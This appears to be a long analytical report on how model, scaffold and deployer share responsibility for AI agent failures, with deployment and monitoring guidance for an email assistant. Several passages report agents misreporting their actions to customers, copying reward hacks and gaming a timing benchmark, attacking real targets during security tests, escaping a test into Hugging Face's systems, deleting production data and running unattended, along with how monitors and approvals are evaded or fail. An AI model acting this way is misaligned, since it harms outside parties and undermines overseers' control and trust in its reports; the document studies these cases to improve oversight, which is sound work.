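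Huyut ran four open-weight models in five scaffolds:

- The pipeline looks everything up in advance and asks the model for one structured decision.
- The tool loop lets the model look things up and act step by step, with the whole manual in its input.
- The search version of that loop leaves the manual out, and the model has to search for the relevant sections.
- The long-memory version adds eighty harmless entries about the customer's history.
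- The reviewer version sends each proposed action and message to a second copy of the same model, which can block it.

Each pairing faced 156 cases, for a total of 3,120 conversations. A case counted as correct if the agent broke no rules and did everything it should have done. Huyut scored the actions the software actually executed, which was sensible because in about 26% of the violations the agent told the customer it had not done what it had just done.

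| Model | Pipeline | Tool loop | Search | Long memory | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.5% | 84.6% | 89.7% | 85.9% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5% | 88.5% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 91.7% | 89.7% | 82.1% | 88.5% | 93.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 93.6% | 92.3% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 92.3% |

The scaffold had a significant effect on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It had no detectable effect on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the evidence for an effect on Gemma was marginal. The Qwen model ranked first of the four models with a reviewer and last when it had to search for the rules.

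A significant result for one model and an insignificant one for another do not establish that scaffolds affect the two models differently. Huyut tested for a difference directly across four models, got p = 0.07, and calls the evidence suggestive. If the scaffolds affected all four models alike, a pattern at least this uneven would turn up about 7% of the time.

Four of the scaffolds were variations on one loop, so the experiment can also separate the effects of individual parts. Adding the reviewer reduced violations from 9.6% of cases to 6.4%, with no increase in wrongly refused requests. Adding the long customer history raised violations from 9.6% to 11.1%. When the model had to search for the rules, it violated them in 17.1% of cases where the search missed the relevant section and 10.3% of cases where the search found it.

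One kind of failure persisted in every scaffold. The models kept miscounting the 14 days customers have to withdraw from a credit agreement, and handled 67% to 71% of these cases correctly. The reviewer did not help, presumably because it was the same model and made the same mistake. The cause seems to lie in the models, at least with their written reasoning turned off, as it was in Huyut's tests. But a scaffold developer could prevent the error with a few lines of ordinary code that count the days, so tracing a failure to the model does not show who is best placed to prevent it.

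Earlier studies of safety had found much smaller effects. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared six models called directly and through three scaffolds. According to Huyut's summary, the type of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in safety scores. Two of the scaffolds performed about as well as direct calls. The third, which splits a question into pieces and merges the answers, lowered scores by 7.3 points, or roughly one additional failure in every 14 questions. In most of those tests the models answered questions, whereas Huyut's agents could move money. But both studies found a small average effect with large differences between models, and both Gringras and Huyut recommend evaluating the model, prompt and scaffold together.

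### Why another large test found so little

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code on 36 research and engineering tasks and found that the choice of scaffold made little difference to their scores. The tasks had limits of 2 to 12 hours, with three runs per task. Each model ran in Claude Code, OpenCode and its own developer's scaffold, which for Opus is Claude Code. On a scale from 0 to 1, no model's best-of-three score varied by more than 0.035 between scaffolds, and the three models always ranked in the same order.

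Best-of-three scores are part of the explanation. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of runs in one scaffold and 80% in another. The chance of at least one success in three runs is then 93.6% in the first and 99.2% in the second, so the 20-point gap shrinks to less than 6. Li and colleagues found larger differences in the averages. Kimi-K2.7-Code averaged 0.055 higher in its own scaffold than in Claude Code, which they interpret as greater stability from run to run. For someone worried about harm, the bad runs matter most. If an agent breaks a rule in 2% of runs in one scaffold and 10% in another, the chance of at least one violation in three runs is about 6% in the first and 27% in the second.

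The result also depends on which scaffolds are compared. Li and colleagues compared mature products built for coding. In *Harness-Bench*, two of the seven scaffolds, Goose and Nanobot, account for most of the large effect. Without them, the gap for Qwen3.8-27B falls from 39.2 points to 6.8, and the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol from 6.6 to 3.3. Including a poorly matched scaffold will make the measured effect of scaffolds large.

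Stronger models also seem to depend less on their scaffold, at least for average scores. In *Harness-Bench*, the scores of models with higher averages varied less between scaffolds. Claude Opus 5.5 passed between 36 and 38 of Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks in every run, whichever scaffold it used. But GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score of the ten models in *Harness-Bench*, and the share of tasks it completed in full still varied by about 9 points between scaffolds.

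These results make it hard to accept the strongest claim in this literature. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that for long tasks and models of similar ability, the scaffold often affects performance more than the model does. They propose splitting the variance of the results into parts due to the model, the scaffold and their interaction. They accept that their claim would be false if the model's part turned out larger in a suitable crossed experiment.

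Applied to the twenty rates in Huyut's table, this split assigns about 25% of the variance to the model, 33% to the scaffold and 42% to the remainder. The remainder mixes interaction with chance, because each case ran only once per pairing. These results, from models of similar ability, give the claim some support. Liu and Han's results count against it, since swapping the model flipped twice as many tasks as swapping the scaffold. They also cite a benchmark on which scores spanned 4.9 points across five scaffolds with the same model, and 16.8 points across twelve models in the same scaffold. Which matters more depends on how different the chosen models and scaffolds are, so there is probably no general answer, but the recommendation to disclose the scaffold holds either way.

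### What the scaffold has already shown the model

Most of these tests started every run with a clean history. They may therefore understate how much a scaffold can change the behaviour of a persistent agent, whose model also receives old notes and results, and perhaps messages from other agents.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work, and some cheated to pass an automatic check. Of the agents who had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those who had previously seen only an empty record. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was marked as rejected.

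So an unchanged model can more than double its rate of cheating because of what it read earlier. An investigator using the swap test would attribute this to the scaffold, but the scaffold only delivered text that another agent had produced. After finding a scaffold effect, the investigator still has to find out who supplied the content.

Li and colleagues had models write down lessons from one task and use them in another. In its first task, Gemini-3.1-Pro recorded a trick it called "semantic mocking". Its next task was to speed up a program that computes SHA-256, a kind of digital fingerprint. The agent computed the answer during the warm-up and returned the stored copy once timing began. Its best score rose by 0.620, though the program had not become any faster. This behaviour required both the model that invented the trick and the notes that preserved it for the next task.

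### When the model makes the difference

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge on the open internet. *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* (Constellation Research, 2026) quotes the institute as saying that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the tests covered seven models and that the most serious case was an attempt to put malicious code into a real open-source project.

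Seventeen of the 19 actions came from one model, which suggests that the model mattered. But this count doesn't establish that the model took such actions at a higher rate, since it may have had more runs, and several actions may have come from the same run. The test conditions also contributed, because the institute had left internet access on and disabled the filters that normally block misuse of the models for hacking. Without internet access, the same model could not have reached anyone outside the test environment.

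Replaying a scenario with changes gives better evidence, as the UK AI Security Institute (2026) did in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. One possible explanation for the attacks was that Mythos 5 had not understood that its target was a real person. Telling the model that the target was real and had nothing to do with the test did not lower the rate of attacks. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. A clearer description of the target therefore seems unlikely to have prevented the attacks.

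The institute also replayed the scenario with newer Claude models, which attacked less often. If nothing else changed, this was a model swap, and the result suggests that the behaviour comes from the model. However, the newer models also wrote more often that they were being tested. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave worse outside one, so the lower rate is only weak evidence of how these models would act in a real office.

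Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, shows much larger differences between models. It measures the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. It also describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store of build files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

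The tracker's front page lists rates by model without identifying the scaffold behind each one, so it gives no basis for crediting the whole 62-point gap to the models. Still, the scaffold is unlikely to explain most of it. The largest effect of a scaffold on conduct in Huyut's bank was 11.5 points, though Vaid's results show that a history of cheating can have a larger effect. The tracker's rates also differ widely between models from the same company, with 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

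METR's comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol with other public models is narrower but controls better for the scaffold, because METR ran all the models in the same one. A deployer choosing between models should look for comparisons like this, preferably run in the scaffold it intends to use.

### Dividing a rise in violations

Even a perfectly measured crossed experiment does not reduce the scaffold's share to one number. Suppose the importer tests two models in two scaffolds for its email assistant and finds these violation rates (the numbers are invented).

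| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 10% |
| Model B | 3% | 4% |

The importer used to run model B in scaffold 1 and now runs model A in scaffold 2. The violation rate has risen from 3% to 10%. How much of that 7-point increase is due to the scaffold?

If the importer changes the scaffold first, the rate rises from 3% to 4%, then to 10% when it changes the model, so the scaffold accounts for 1 point and the model for 6. If it changes the model first, the rate falls from 3% to 2%, then rises to 10% with the new scaffold, so the scaffold accounts for 8 points and the model for minus 1.

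Both calculations are correct. The scaffold's effect depends on which model is in it, so the order of the changes affects the answer. A common solution is to average over the possible orders, which game theorists call the Shapley value:

scaffold's share = (1 + 8) / 2 = 4.5 points

model's share = (6 − 1) / 2 = 2.5 points

The shares add up to 7, though the causal contributions of Hu and colleagues need not. But each share is an average over two histories, at most one of which happened. Each share also depends on the starting point. If the importer had already been running model B in scaffold 2, the increase would have been 6 points, all from the change of model.

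The number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of parts. To divide an increase among the model, the scaffold, an add-on and a change in permissions, an investigator has to test 16 combinations and account for 24 possible orders of changing the four parts. Each combination must also be run many times. At the usual 5% significance level, the importer needs about 140 independent runs per pairing for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 2% and 10%, and about 5,300 for the difference between 3% and 4%.

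Suppose the importer installed scaffold 2 in the spring, and violations rose from 3% to 4%. In the summer it switched from model B to model A because the provider had published an accurate comparison, made in scaffold 1, in which A broke fewer rules. Violations then rose to 10%. The scaffold's average share is still 4.5 points, against 2.5 for the model, but we can't tell from these figures who deserves blame. The spring increase was too small for a reasonable test to catch. About 280 runs of each model in scaffold 2 would probably have revealed the summer increase before Ines and her colleagues used the new version. The importer or a scaffold developer that advertised support for model A could have made those runs. The provider could have warned customers that its comparison applied to one scaffold. Whether any of them should have done so depends on what each knew and had promised.

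## Setting up a deployment so that someone answers for it

If the deployer writes down what each party knows and promises before the agent starts work, both are much easier to establish later. Two sets of official guidance cover most of the decisions involved. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with five other cyber agencies, from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. Its design advice is for developers, its development advice is for developers and vendors, and its advice on deployment and operation is for vendors and "operators", who are roughly the deployers. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority issued its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and revised it in May after comments from more than 60 companies. The framework is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build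 or buy them. Neither document is binding. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023) had already set out many of the same ideas.

The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. Taken literally, this rules out the furniture importer's email assistant, which works in mailboxes full of confidential prices. IMDA is more permissive and asks deployers to match the controls to the risk. The importer can largely satisfy both by moving the prices to where the agent can't access them.

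### The accountable person

The importer has three candidates to answer for the agent. Ines types the requests but can't change the agent's permissions. The IT manager can change them but doesn't know which supplier may see which price. The head of purchasing knows this and can refuse the whole deployment, so he is the best choice, with the IT manager as his deputy for switching the agent off.

Other people can still have duties. In an example from IMDA, the consultancy PwC Singapore divides the work on a report-drafting agent among risk advisers, builders and reviewers, while one "use case owner" remains accountable for its responsible use. IMDA would also let an organisation tie an agent's identity to a department or a supervising agent. That seems too weak, because a supervising agent cannot answer a supplier's complaint, and everyone in a department can assume that a colleague is watching.

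An owner in name only is easy to spot. They learn about the agent's new permissions from someone else, or they have left the company and the agent still runs under their name.

### The goal

The instruction "Keep the suppliers up to date on the June order" doesn't specify which suppliers the agent should contact, what it may tell them or when it should stop. A version that specifies all three is "Tell the four suppliers on this list when a delivery date changes, until the order arrives."

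The importer should also ask whether it needs an agent for this. An ordinary program could email the new date whenever someone changes it in the order system. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners suggest considering alternatives like this, or dropping a low-value task altogether. The reason to use an agent is that suppliers write back with questions.

A goal needs prohibitions as well, because an agent may reach it in an unwelcome way. In the agencies' example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts. But an agent may not follow a prohibition in its prompt. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, mentions an agent that deleted a company's production data while trying to fix a problem, although its instructions ruled out destructive commands. IMDA therefore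 prefers limits that the software enforces. For example, the software can stop an agent from opening the price lists, so that their secrecy doesn't depend on an instruction.

If staff find themselves arguing about whether something the agent did was part of its job, the goal was too loose.

### Identity and permissions

The quickest way to connect the assistant is to let it log in as Ines. It can then read everything she can, the mail service records its emails as hers, and nobody can lock it out without locking her out too. This is easy to do by accident with OpenClaw. According to IMDA's *Case Study* (2026) on deploying it, the agent inherits the privileges of whichever user account installs it, including access to stored keys and tokens unless the deployer turns on sandboxing.

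The alternative is a separate account with its own credentials. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends credentials that expire when the job is done, and gives an email assistant with write access to any inbox as an example of excessive permission. IMDA adds that people should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. The importer could set up a mailbox for the assistant and forward only the four suppliers' messages about the June order to it. The assistant would send from its own address and never see Ines's other mail.

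The agent doesn't need to hold the credentials either. IMDA describes a setup where the agent sends its request with a placeholder, and a separate program replaces it with the real token before the request leaves the system. The same program can block connections to services that aren't on an approved list.

Permissions also cover who may give the agent orders. Once someone connects OpenClaw to a shared Slack channel, it may accept instructions from anyone there. In one of the agencies' hypothetical scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a procurement agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step.

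Signs of shared credentials are activity under Ines's name while she was asleep, or two systems that both fail when she changes her password.

### The heartbeat and the spending cap

For the June order, the agent can start when a supplier writes. A timer is useful only for noticing when an expected reply hasn't come, such as a supplier's confirmation of a date, and one run each morning is enough for that. OpenClaw's default is to run every 30 minutes, which is much more often than this task needs. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, the heartbeat is now an ordinary timed job, which setup creates under the name "Proactive check". A deployer who doesn't want the job has to delete it, and it stays deleted after restarts and updates.

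Suzuki Shoten's *OpenClaw Heartbeat Gone Wrong*, an operator's account of its own mistake, describes what happened during an unplanned heartbeat. Between 02:47 and 05:24 on 29 March 2026, the operator's agent read memory files, ran commands and edited files with nobody watching. It made 19 tool calls and spent $1.29, while the operator had expected about three cents a day. The heartbeat's checklist contained only a template comment, but another file contained instructions to check the size of the conversation after every response and archive it if it had grown too long. Each check made the conversation longer, which helped keep the loop going.

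Suzuki Shoten's main lesson is that a model can read an empty checklist as permission to decide for itself, but this is probably only half of the explanation. The agent's standing instructions also told it not to simply report that all was well, and to "proactively find tasks and execute them". It therefore already had written permission to act, and the empty checklist did not restrict it. The account leaves open whether the operator wrote that line or took it from a template, which would matter in deciding who should have caught it.

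By July, OpenClaw was documented to skip the heartbeat for a checklist like this one, so either the March version behaved differently or something else started the run. Deployers should not rely on how OpenClaw treats an empty file. They can write "do nothing" in the checklist or delete the job itself, since deleting only the checklist leaves the heartbeat running.

A longer interval between heartbeats might not have helped much. Heartbeats arrive as user messages, and the session contained only two user messages and 21 from the model, so most of the activity seems to have come from one or two runs. A cap on turns would have stopped the model sooner.

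Suzuki Shoten found no feature in OpenClaw that detects a runaway agent, and recommends a monthly spending cap at the model provider. A daily cap is better because it stops a runaway agent sooner. The agent was expected to cost three cents a day, so a monthly cap at ten times normal spending would be $9. It was spending about 49 cents an hour and would have taken about 18 hours to reach that cap. A daily cap at ten times normal spending would be 30 cents, and would have stopped the agent after about 37 minutes.

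Money is a poor measure of harm, though, since emailing a price list to a competitor may cost less than a cent. The importer also needs a daily limit on emails. That limit matters even more for anyone who copies Suzuki Shoten's final remedy of moving the heartbeat to a free model on its own computer, because a runaway there would never appear on a bill.

### Approvals

People who have to approve every action stop reading the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of this coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so this figure is weak evidence by itself. Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Each session included one prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused. About 17% refused when the prompt came early in a session,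 and about 5% when it came after 50 or more others.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked on an artificial project where they had nothing to lose, so purchasers guarding their own company's prices might do better. The artificial project does less to explain why testers became less careful as the prompts added up. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. This suggests that people read some requests properly, though they may simply have more opinions about plans than about commands.

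So the importer should ask for few approvals and make each one easy to judge. IMDA recommends approvals for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and counts sending communications as irreversible, but approving every email would bring the fatigue back. A reasonable rule is to let the agent send a delivery date to a listed address without approval, since a second email can correct a wrong date. Emails that go to a new recipient, include an attachment or cover any other subject would need approval. The Australian Cyber Security Centre insists that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval.

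The request should show the full address and the attachment's name. If nobody answers, the scaffold should refuse the action, as IMDA advises when the approver is unreachable.

IMDA suggests checking whether approvals still work by tracking how often reviewers reject or change requests and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate could mean that reviewers have stopped checking carefully or that the agent makes few mistakes. To find out which, the importer can borrow Anthropic's method and occasionally plant a request with the wrong address, using a copy of the agent that cannot send anything.

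### The expiry date

The DRCF (2026), a forum of UK regulators, collected suggestions from companies that work with agents. One was "intent-expiry", under which a task such as finding a mortgage ends when the customer has secured one. This matches what the user meant, but a model may fail to detect that the event has happened. A fixed end date is cruder but more reliable. The importer can use both and stop at whichever comes first.

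An agent's credential should include the date its permission ends. The agent's note about the leg maker had lost the words "this week", and the agent went on sending stock figures. If the token for that task had expired on Friday, the faulty note would have done no harm. Terminal 3, a company in IMDA's collection of examples, issues its payroll agent a new authorisation every month. A human resources director sets which records the agent may use and the most it may transfer in total, and hardware outside the agent blocks anything beyond those limits.

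Renewing an agent's access token by hand is a nuisance, so someone will eventually automate it. If the token renews without a person's decision, its expiry date no longer limits how long the agent can act. The usual result is an agent that still writes to suppliers about an order that arrived weeks ago.

### A test that it stops

Turning off the heartbeat is not enough, because other timed jobs and finished background commands can still start runs.

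IMDA advises keeping the kill switch, the rules for outgoing connections and the logs where the agent cannot change them. The importer's first step is to revoke the token at the mail service, which stops the emails even if a run continues. The IT manager then stops the Gateway and lists all timed jobs, including disabled ones.

Copies of an agent can be forgotten and left running. The importer made one to investigate the messages at three in the morning. Restoring a backup can create another, because OpenClaw's instructions for undoing an update put the old version in a separate directory. If both versions run, two agents do the same jobs. Giving each copy its own token makes a forgotten one visible at the mail service.

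To test its fix, Suzuki Shoten stopped the heartbeat and all timed jobs, then left the server idle for more than half an hour. The bill stayed at $8.97. This is a good, easy check, but it would miss a weekly job that someone forgot to disable and any job that runs on a free local model. The importer should wait at least as long as the longest interval between jobs and also read the mail service's log.

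The same session is a good time to test whether the agent will take forbidden actions. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) recommends that organisations run such tests before launch. IMDA describes how the consultancy Knovel tested a property company's agent by logging in as users with restricted access and asking, over several turns, for other departments' figures. Ines could ask the email assistant to forward a price list and then decline the approval. The assistant fails the test if it finds another way to send the list.

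Many people's first reaction in an emergency is to restart the computer. By default, OpenClaw keeps its logs in a temporary folder that a restart empties, so the deployer should redirect them to permanent storage beforehand. A restart may also fail to fix a compromised agent, because a planted instruction can survive in its memory. Both Singaporean agencies recommend rebuilding a compromised agent from a clean version.

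### Whom to tell

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners ask organisations to write and test a procedure for handling incidents, and IMDA asks them to give users a human contact. The supplier whose prices leaked is not a user, so the importer should put a contact in the footer of every email the agent sends.

The contact address for complaints must not be the agent's own, because the importer's agent sorts incoming mail and might put a complaint about itself in with routine correspondence. A telephone number avoids the problem. The importer also needs to decide in advance who informs an affected supplier, since each colleague may otherwise assume that another has called. Some laws set deadlines for this notice.

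### What the deployer cannot fix

The importer cannot retrain the model. It can choose another, check the output or give the agent less to do.

Defaults are harder to deal with, because other parties can change them. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans used the automated check instead of asking a person, unless the user or an administrator had already set a default. When OpenClaw converts old heartbeats into timed jobs, it drops the heartbeat's chosen model if that model is not on the agent's permitted list. The job then uses the model OpenClaw would normally select. OpenClaw reports the change, but someone has to read the report. Deployers should explicitly set every option they rely on, even where it matches the current default.

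Some weaknesses are in the scaffold's own code. Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, examined OpenClaw's code as it stood in March 2026. The sandbox was off by default, a compromised agent could alter its own logs, and nothing checked whether a plugin kept to the permissions it declared. Ge did not attack a running installation, and OpenClaw has changed since. A deployer can turn on the sandbox and store the logs elsewhere, but has no easy way to verify a plugin and may have to do without the plugin.

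The importer has to install updates promptly, even when the current version works, because they fix security flaws. IMDA cites a count of more than 400 reported vulnerabilities in OpenClaw by late April 2026, over ten of them critical. An update may also change the agent's behaviour, so the importer has to repeat its tests on a copy each time.

### The record for the email assistant

After the leak, the importer's record might look like this. The names, dates and limits are invented.

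| Decision | Entry |
|---|---|
| Accountable person | Joost Brandt, head of purchasing. Karin Moll, IT manager, is his deputy. Either may stop the agent without asking anyone. |
| Task | Tell the four listed suppliers about delivery dates for the June order and answer their questions about dates. |
| Outside the task | Prices, contract terms, new orders, changes to orders. |
| Identity and access | Own mailbox and token. Reads forwarded mail about the June order and sends from its own address. No price lists, web browser or command line. |
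| Starts when | A listed supplier writes, and at 9:00 on weekdays. "Proactive check" deleted. |
| Limits | 20 emails and $1 a day; 15 turns per run. |
| Approval | Ines approves new recipients, attachments and any subject except dates. After four hours without an answer, the scaffold refuses. |
| Expiry | When the order arrives or on 30 June, whichever is first. Only Joost Brandt can renew. |
| Stop test | 28 to 30 April, by Karin Moll. Token revoked, Gateway stopped, jobs and test copy disabled. The mail service logged no emails in 48 hours. |
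| If something goes wrong | Call Karin Moll, who stops the agent and saves the logs. Joost Brandt calls affected suppliers the same day. |
| Retest | After any change of model, scaffold version, plugin or permission. |

IMDA advises deployers to settle obligations in their contracts and to reconsider the deployment where there are gaps. The last column of the next table lists what the importer has done about each gap.

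| Party | Has promised | Has not promised | What the importer does about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | To keep this model available until 30 June | That the model will follow every instruction | Limits access and requires approvals |
| Scaffold developer | To list changed defaults in its release notes | That it has tested this model in this scaffold | Tests the pairing itself |
| Plugin author | Nothing | To warn when two names match | Has removed the plugin and uses a fixed list of addresses |
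| Importer | To keep suppliers' prices confidential and report a leak the same day | That the agent will make no mistakes | Puts a telephone number in every email |
| Ines | To check the address and attachment before approving | To watch the agent outside working hours | Allows timed runs only on weekday mornings |
| Suppliers | Nothing | To check the agent's messages for errors | Corrects wrong dates itself |

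## Deciding where monitoring should sit

According to the furniture importer's record, Karin Moll, the IT manager, stops the email assistant if something goes wrong. But she can do that only after someone notices a problem, and nobody was watching on the night of the leak. Monitoring means that people or software check an agent's behaviour during a run or soon afterwards, while there is still time to act. It can take place at the model provider, in the scaffold or at the deployer.

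### What is visible from each place

When the agent sent the price list to a competitor, much of the evidence passed through the provider's computers. They received Ines's request, the address from the add-on and finally the word "sent", and they produced any reasoning the model wrote before requesting the email. But nothing in this text showed that the address belonged to the wrong company. The scaffold handled the same text, the trigger that started the run and the finished email before it was sent, but only the importer knew which companies could see the prices.

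| Place | What is visible | What is missing | What someone there can stop | How fast | Cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Inputs, reasoning and outputs for many customers | Most of what an action did; everything, if the weights run on someone else's machine | The model's replies; a customer's access | Seconds for an automatic block, longer if staff decide | High, since one company examines many others' private text |
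| Scaffold | Every trigger, memory write and tool call | What the user meant; what happened after the action | A single tool call or a whole run | Before the action | Low if records stay with the deployer, high if they go to the scaffold developer |
| Deployer | The purpose of the task; mail logs, bills and complaints | Other deployers' problems; the model's reasoning, unless the provider shares it | Credentials, timed jobs, the whole deployment | Minutes with someone on duty, otherwise the next working day | Moderate, since an employer may read staff correspondence |
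| Affected outsider | The act, or only its effects | Who runs the agent, and why it acted | Its own dealings with the sender | After the act | Low for the outsider, but tracing the agent may expose its user |

Whether a scaffold's developer can take part in monitoring at the scaffold depends on where the scaffold runs. OpenClaw runs on the deployer's own computer, so its developers learn nothing about Ines's agent unless the software reports back to them. The importer does the monitoring, with whatever tools the developers built. A developer that hosts its scaffold as an online service can read the records itself.

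What a provider can see also depends on where the model runs. If a deployer downloads the weights of a Qwen model and runs them on its own machine, the company that trained the model receives no data about its use. If a hosting company runs the weights, it can see what a provider would normally see, though it may know less about the model than the company that trained it.

A provider that does run the model can notice patterns across its customers. If the importer's faulty add-on misdirected one email at each of forty companies, the provider could find all forty mistakes, while each company would see only its own.

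Even with the full text, a provider can misjudge what its model's actions did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Someone who read only the instructions would have thought the targets were simulated. One of these incidents happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August.

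*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) divides an agent into seven layers, such as memory and tool execution, and argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. Harm often spreads between layers, however. A false note in memory may later lead to an email that a check on outgoing mail can stop. Still, the argument is a reason not to rely on a single monitor at the provider.

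### What providers' own monitoring has shown

The most useful published numbers come from AI companies that monitored their own agents. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then expanded its chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software examines a model's reasoning along with its actions.

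OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new monitoring system in which detectors check the model's internal activity at every token it produces, which only someone who runs the weights can do. The detectors pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the reasoning, the tool calls and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after the system surfaces something concerning. For the most serious alerts, it pages them and expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

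OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. At that rate, monitoring an agent that costs $1 a day to run would add 20 cents a day. The overhead varies substantially between training and evaluation workloads, and it could be quite different for an email assistant. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI will not bill customers for the monitoring.

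OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. OpenAI's existing chain-of-thought monitors did not run on these tests, and the alert that uncovered the intrusion came on 19 July, eight days after the breach began. By this estimate, the current system would have raised the alarm more than nine days earlier.

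But OpenAI made this estimate after using its investigation to make the monitor better at detecting this kind of behaviour. The same monitor may do worse on an incident nobody has studied yet. And an early alert helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes an alert on 27 June that led staff to discover agents misusing a shared internal service. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

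Alerts of this kind are also too slow for some harms. Two periods of 30 minutes are short compared with an intrusion that lasts for days, but the price list left the importer's mailbox in seconds. To prevent that, a check has to run before the tool call. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has such a check, called auto-review. A second model examines tool calls that need elevated permissions and blocks risky ones or asks the user. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the incident's runs that it tested.

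Access to a model's reasoning gives the provider an advantage in monitoring. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that in almost every setting, monitoring the reasoning was substantially more effective than monitoring only actions and final outputs. Some providers do not show customers the full reasoning, so a deployer may have to rely on actions and outputs alone.

This advantage may not last. OpenAI's study found that reinforcement learning at the scales then in use did not appear to make models much harder to monitor. But the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports, based on the institute's pre-release tests of models, that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. A record of tool calls remains useful even if the reasoning becomes less informative.

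A monitor also has to cover the agents that cause harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company monitors internal use of its models, and treats checks of past activity separately from controls that block an action. A security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that roughly half of agent text reaches the main monitor. A second stage removes false alarms and leaves about 50 runs a week for researchers to read. If harmful actions were spread evenly across agent text, a monitor that covered half the text and flagged 90% of the harmful actions in it would flag 45% of all harmful actions. That share would be higher if more of the harm occurred in the covered half, and lower if less did.

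METR's external review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), assessed the claim that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intends. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of safeguards or training. They thought the report was far from enough to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

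The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the monitors. However, a METR staff member had spent three weeks testing the monitoring system earlier in the year and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted Jurkovic and colleagues' review but did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

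A deployer therefore can't tell from a provider's public description how well its monitoring works. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test specific claims, including that monitors cover every internal use, would detect a rogue agent and can themselves be trusted. The last claim matters because developers often build monitors from their own models, which may make the same mistakes as the agent, as the reviewer in Huyut's simulated bank did.

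### Twelve hundred alerts a day

A monitor with an impressive detection rate can still overwhelm the people who read its alerts. Suppose a company runs a thousand agents with 30-minute heartbeats, and each agent makes five tool calls per turn. That gives

1,000 × 48 × 5 = 240,000 actions a day

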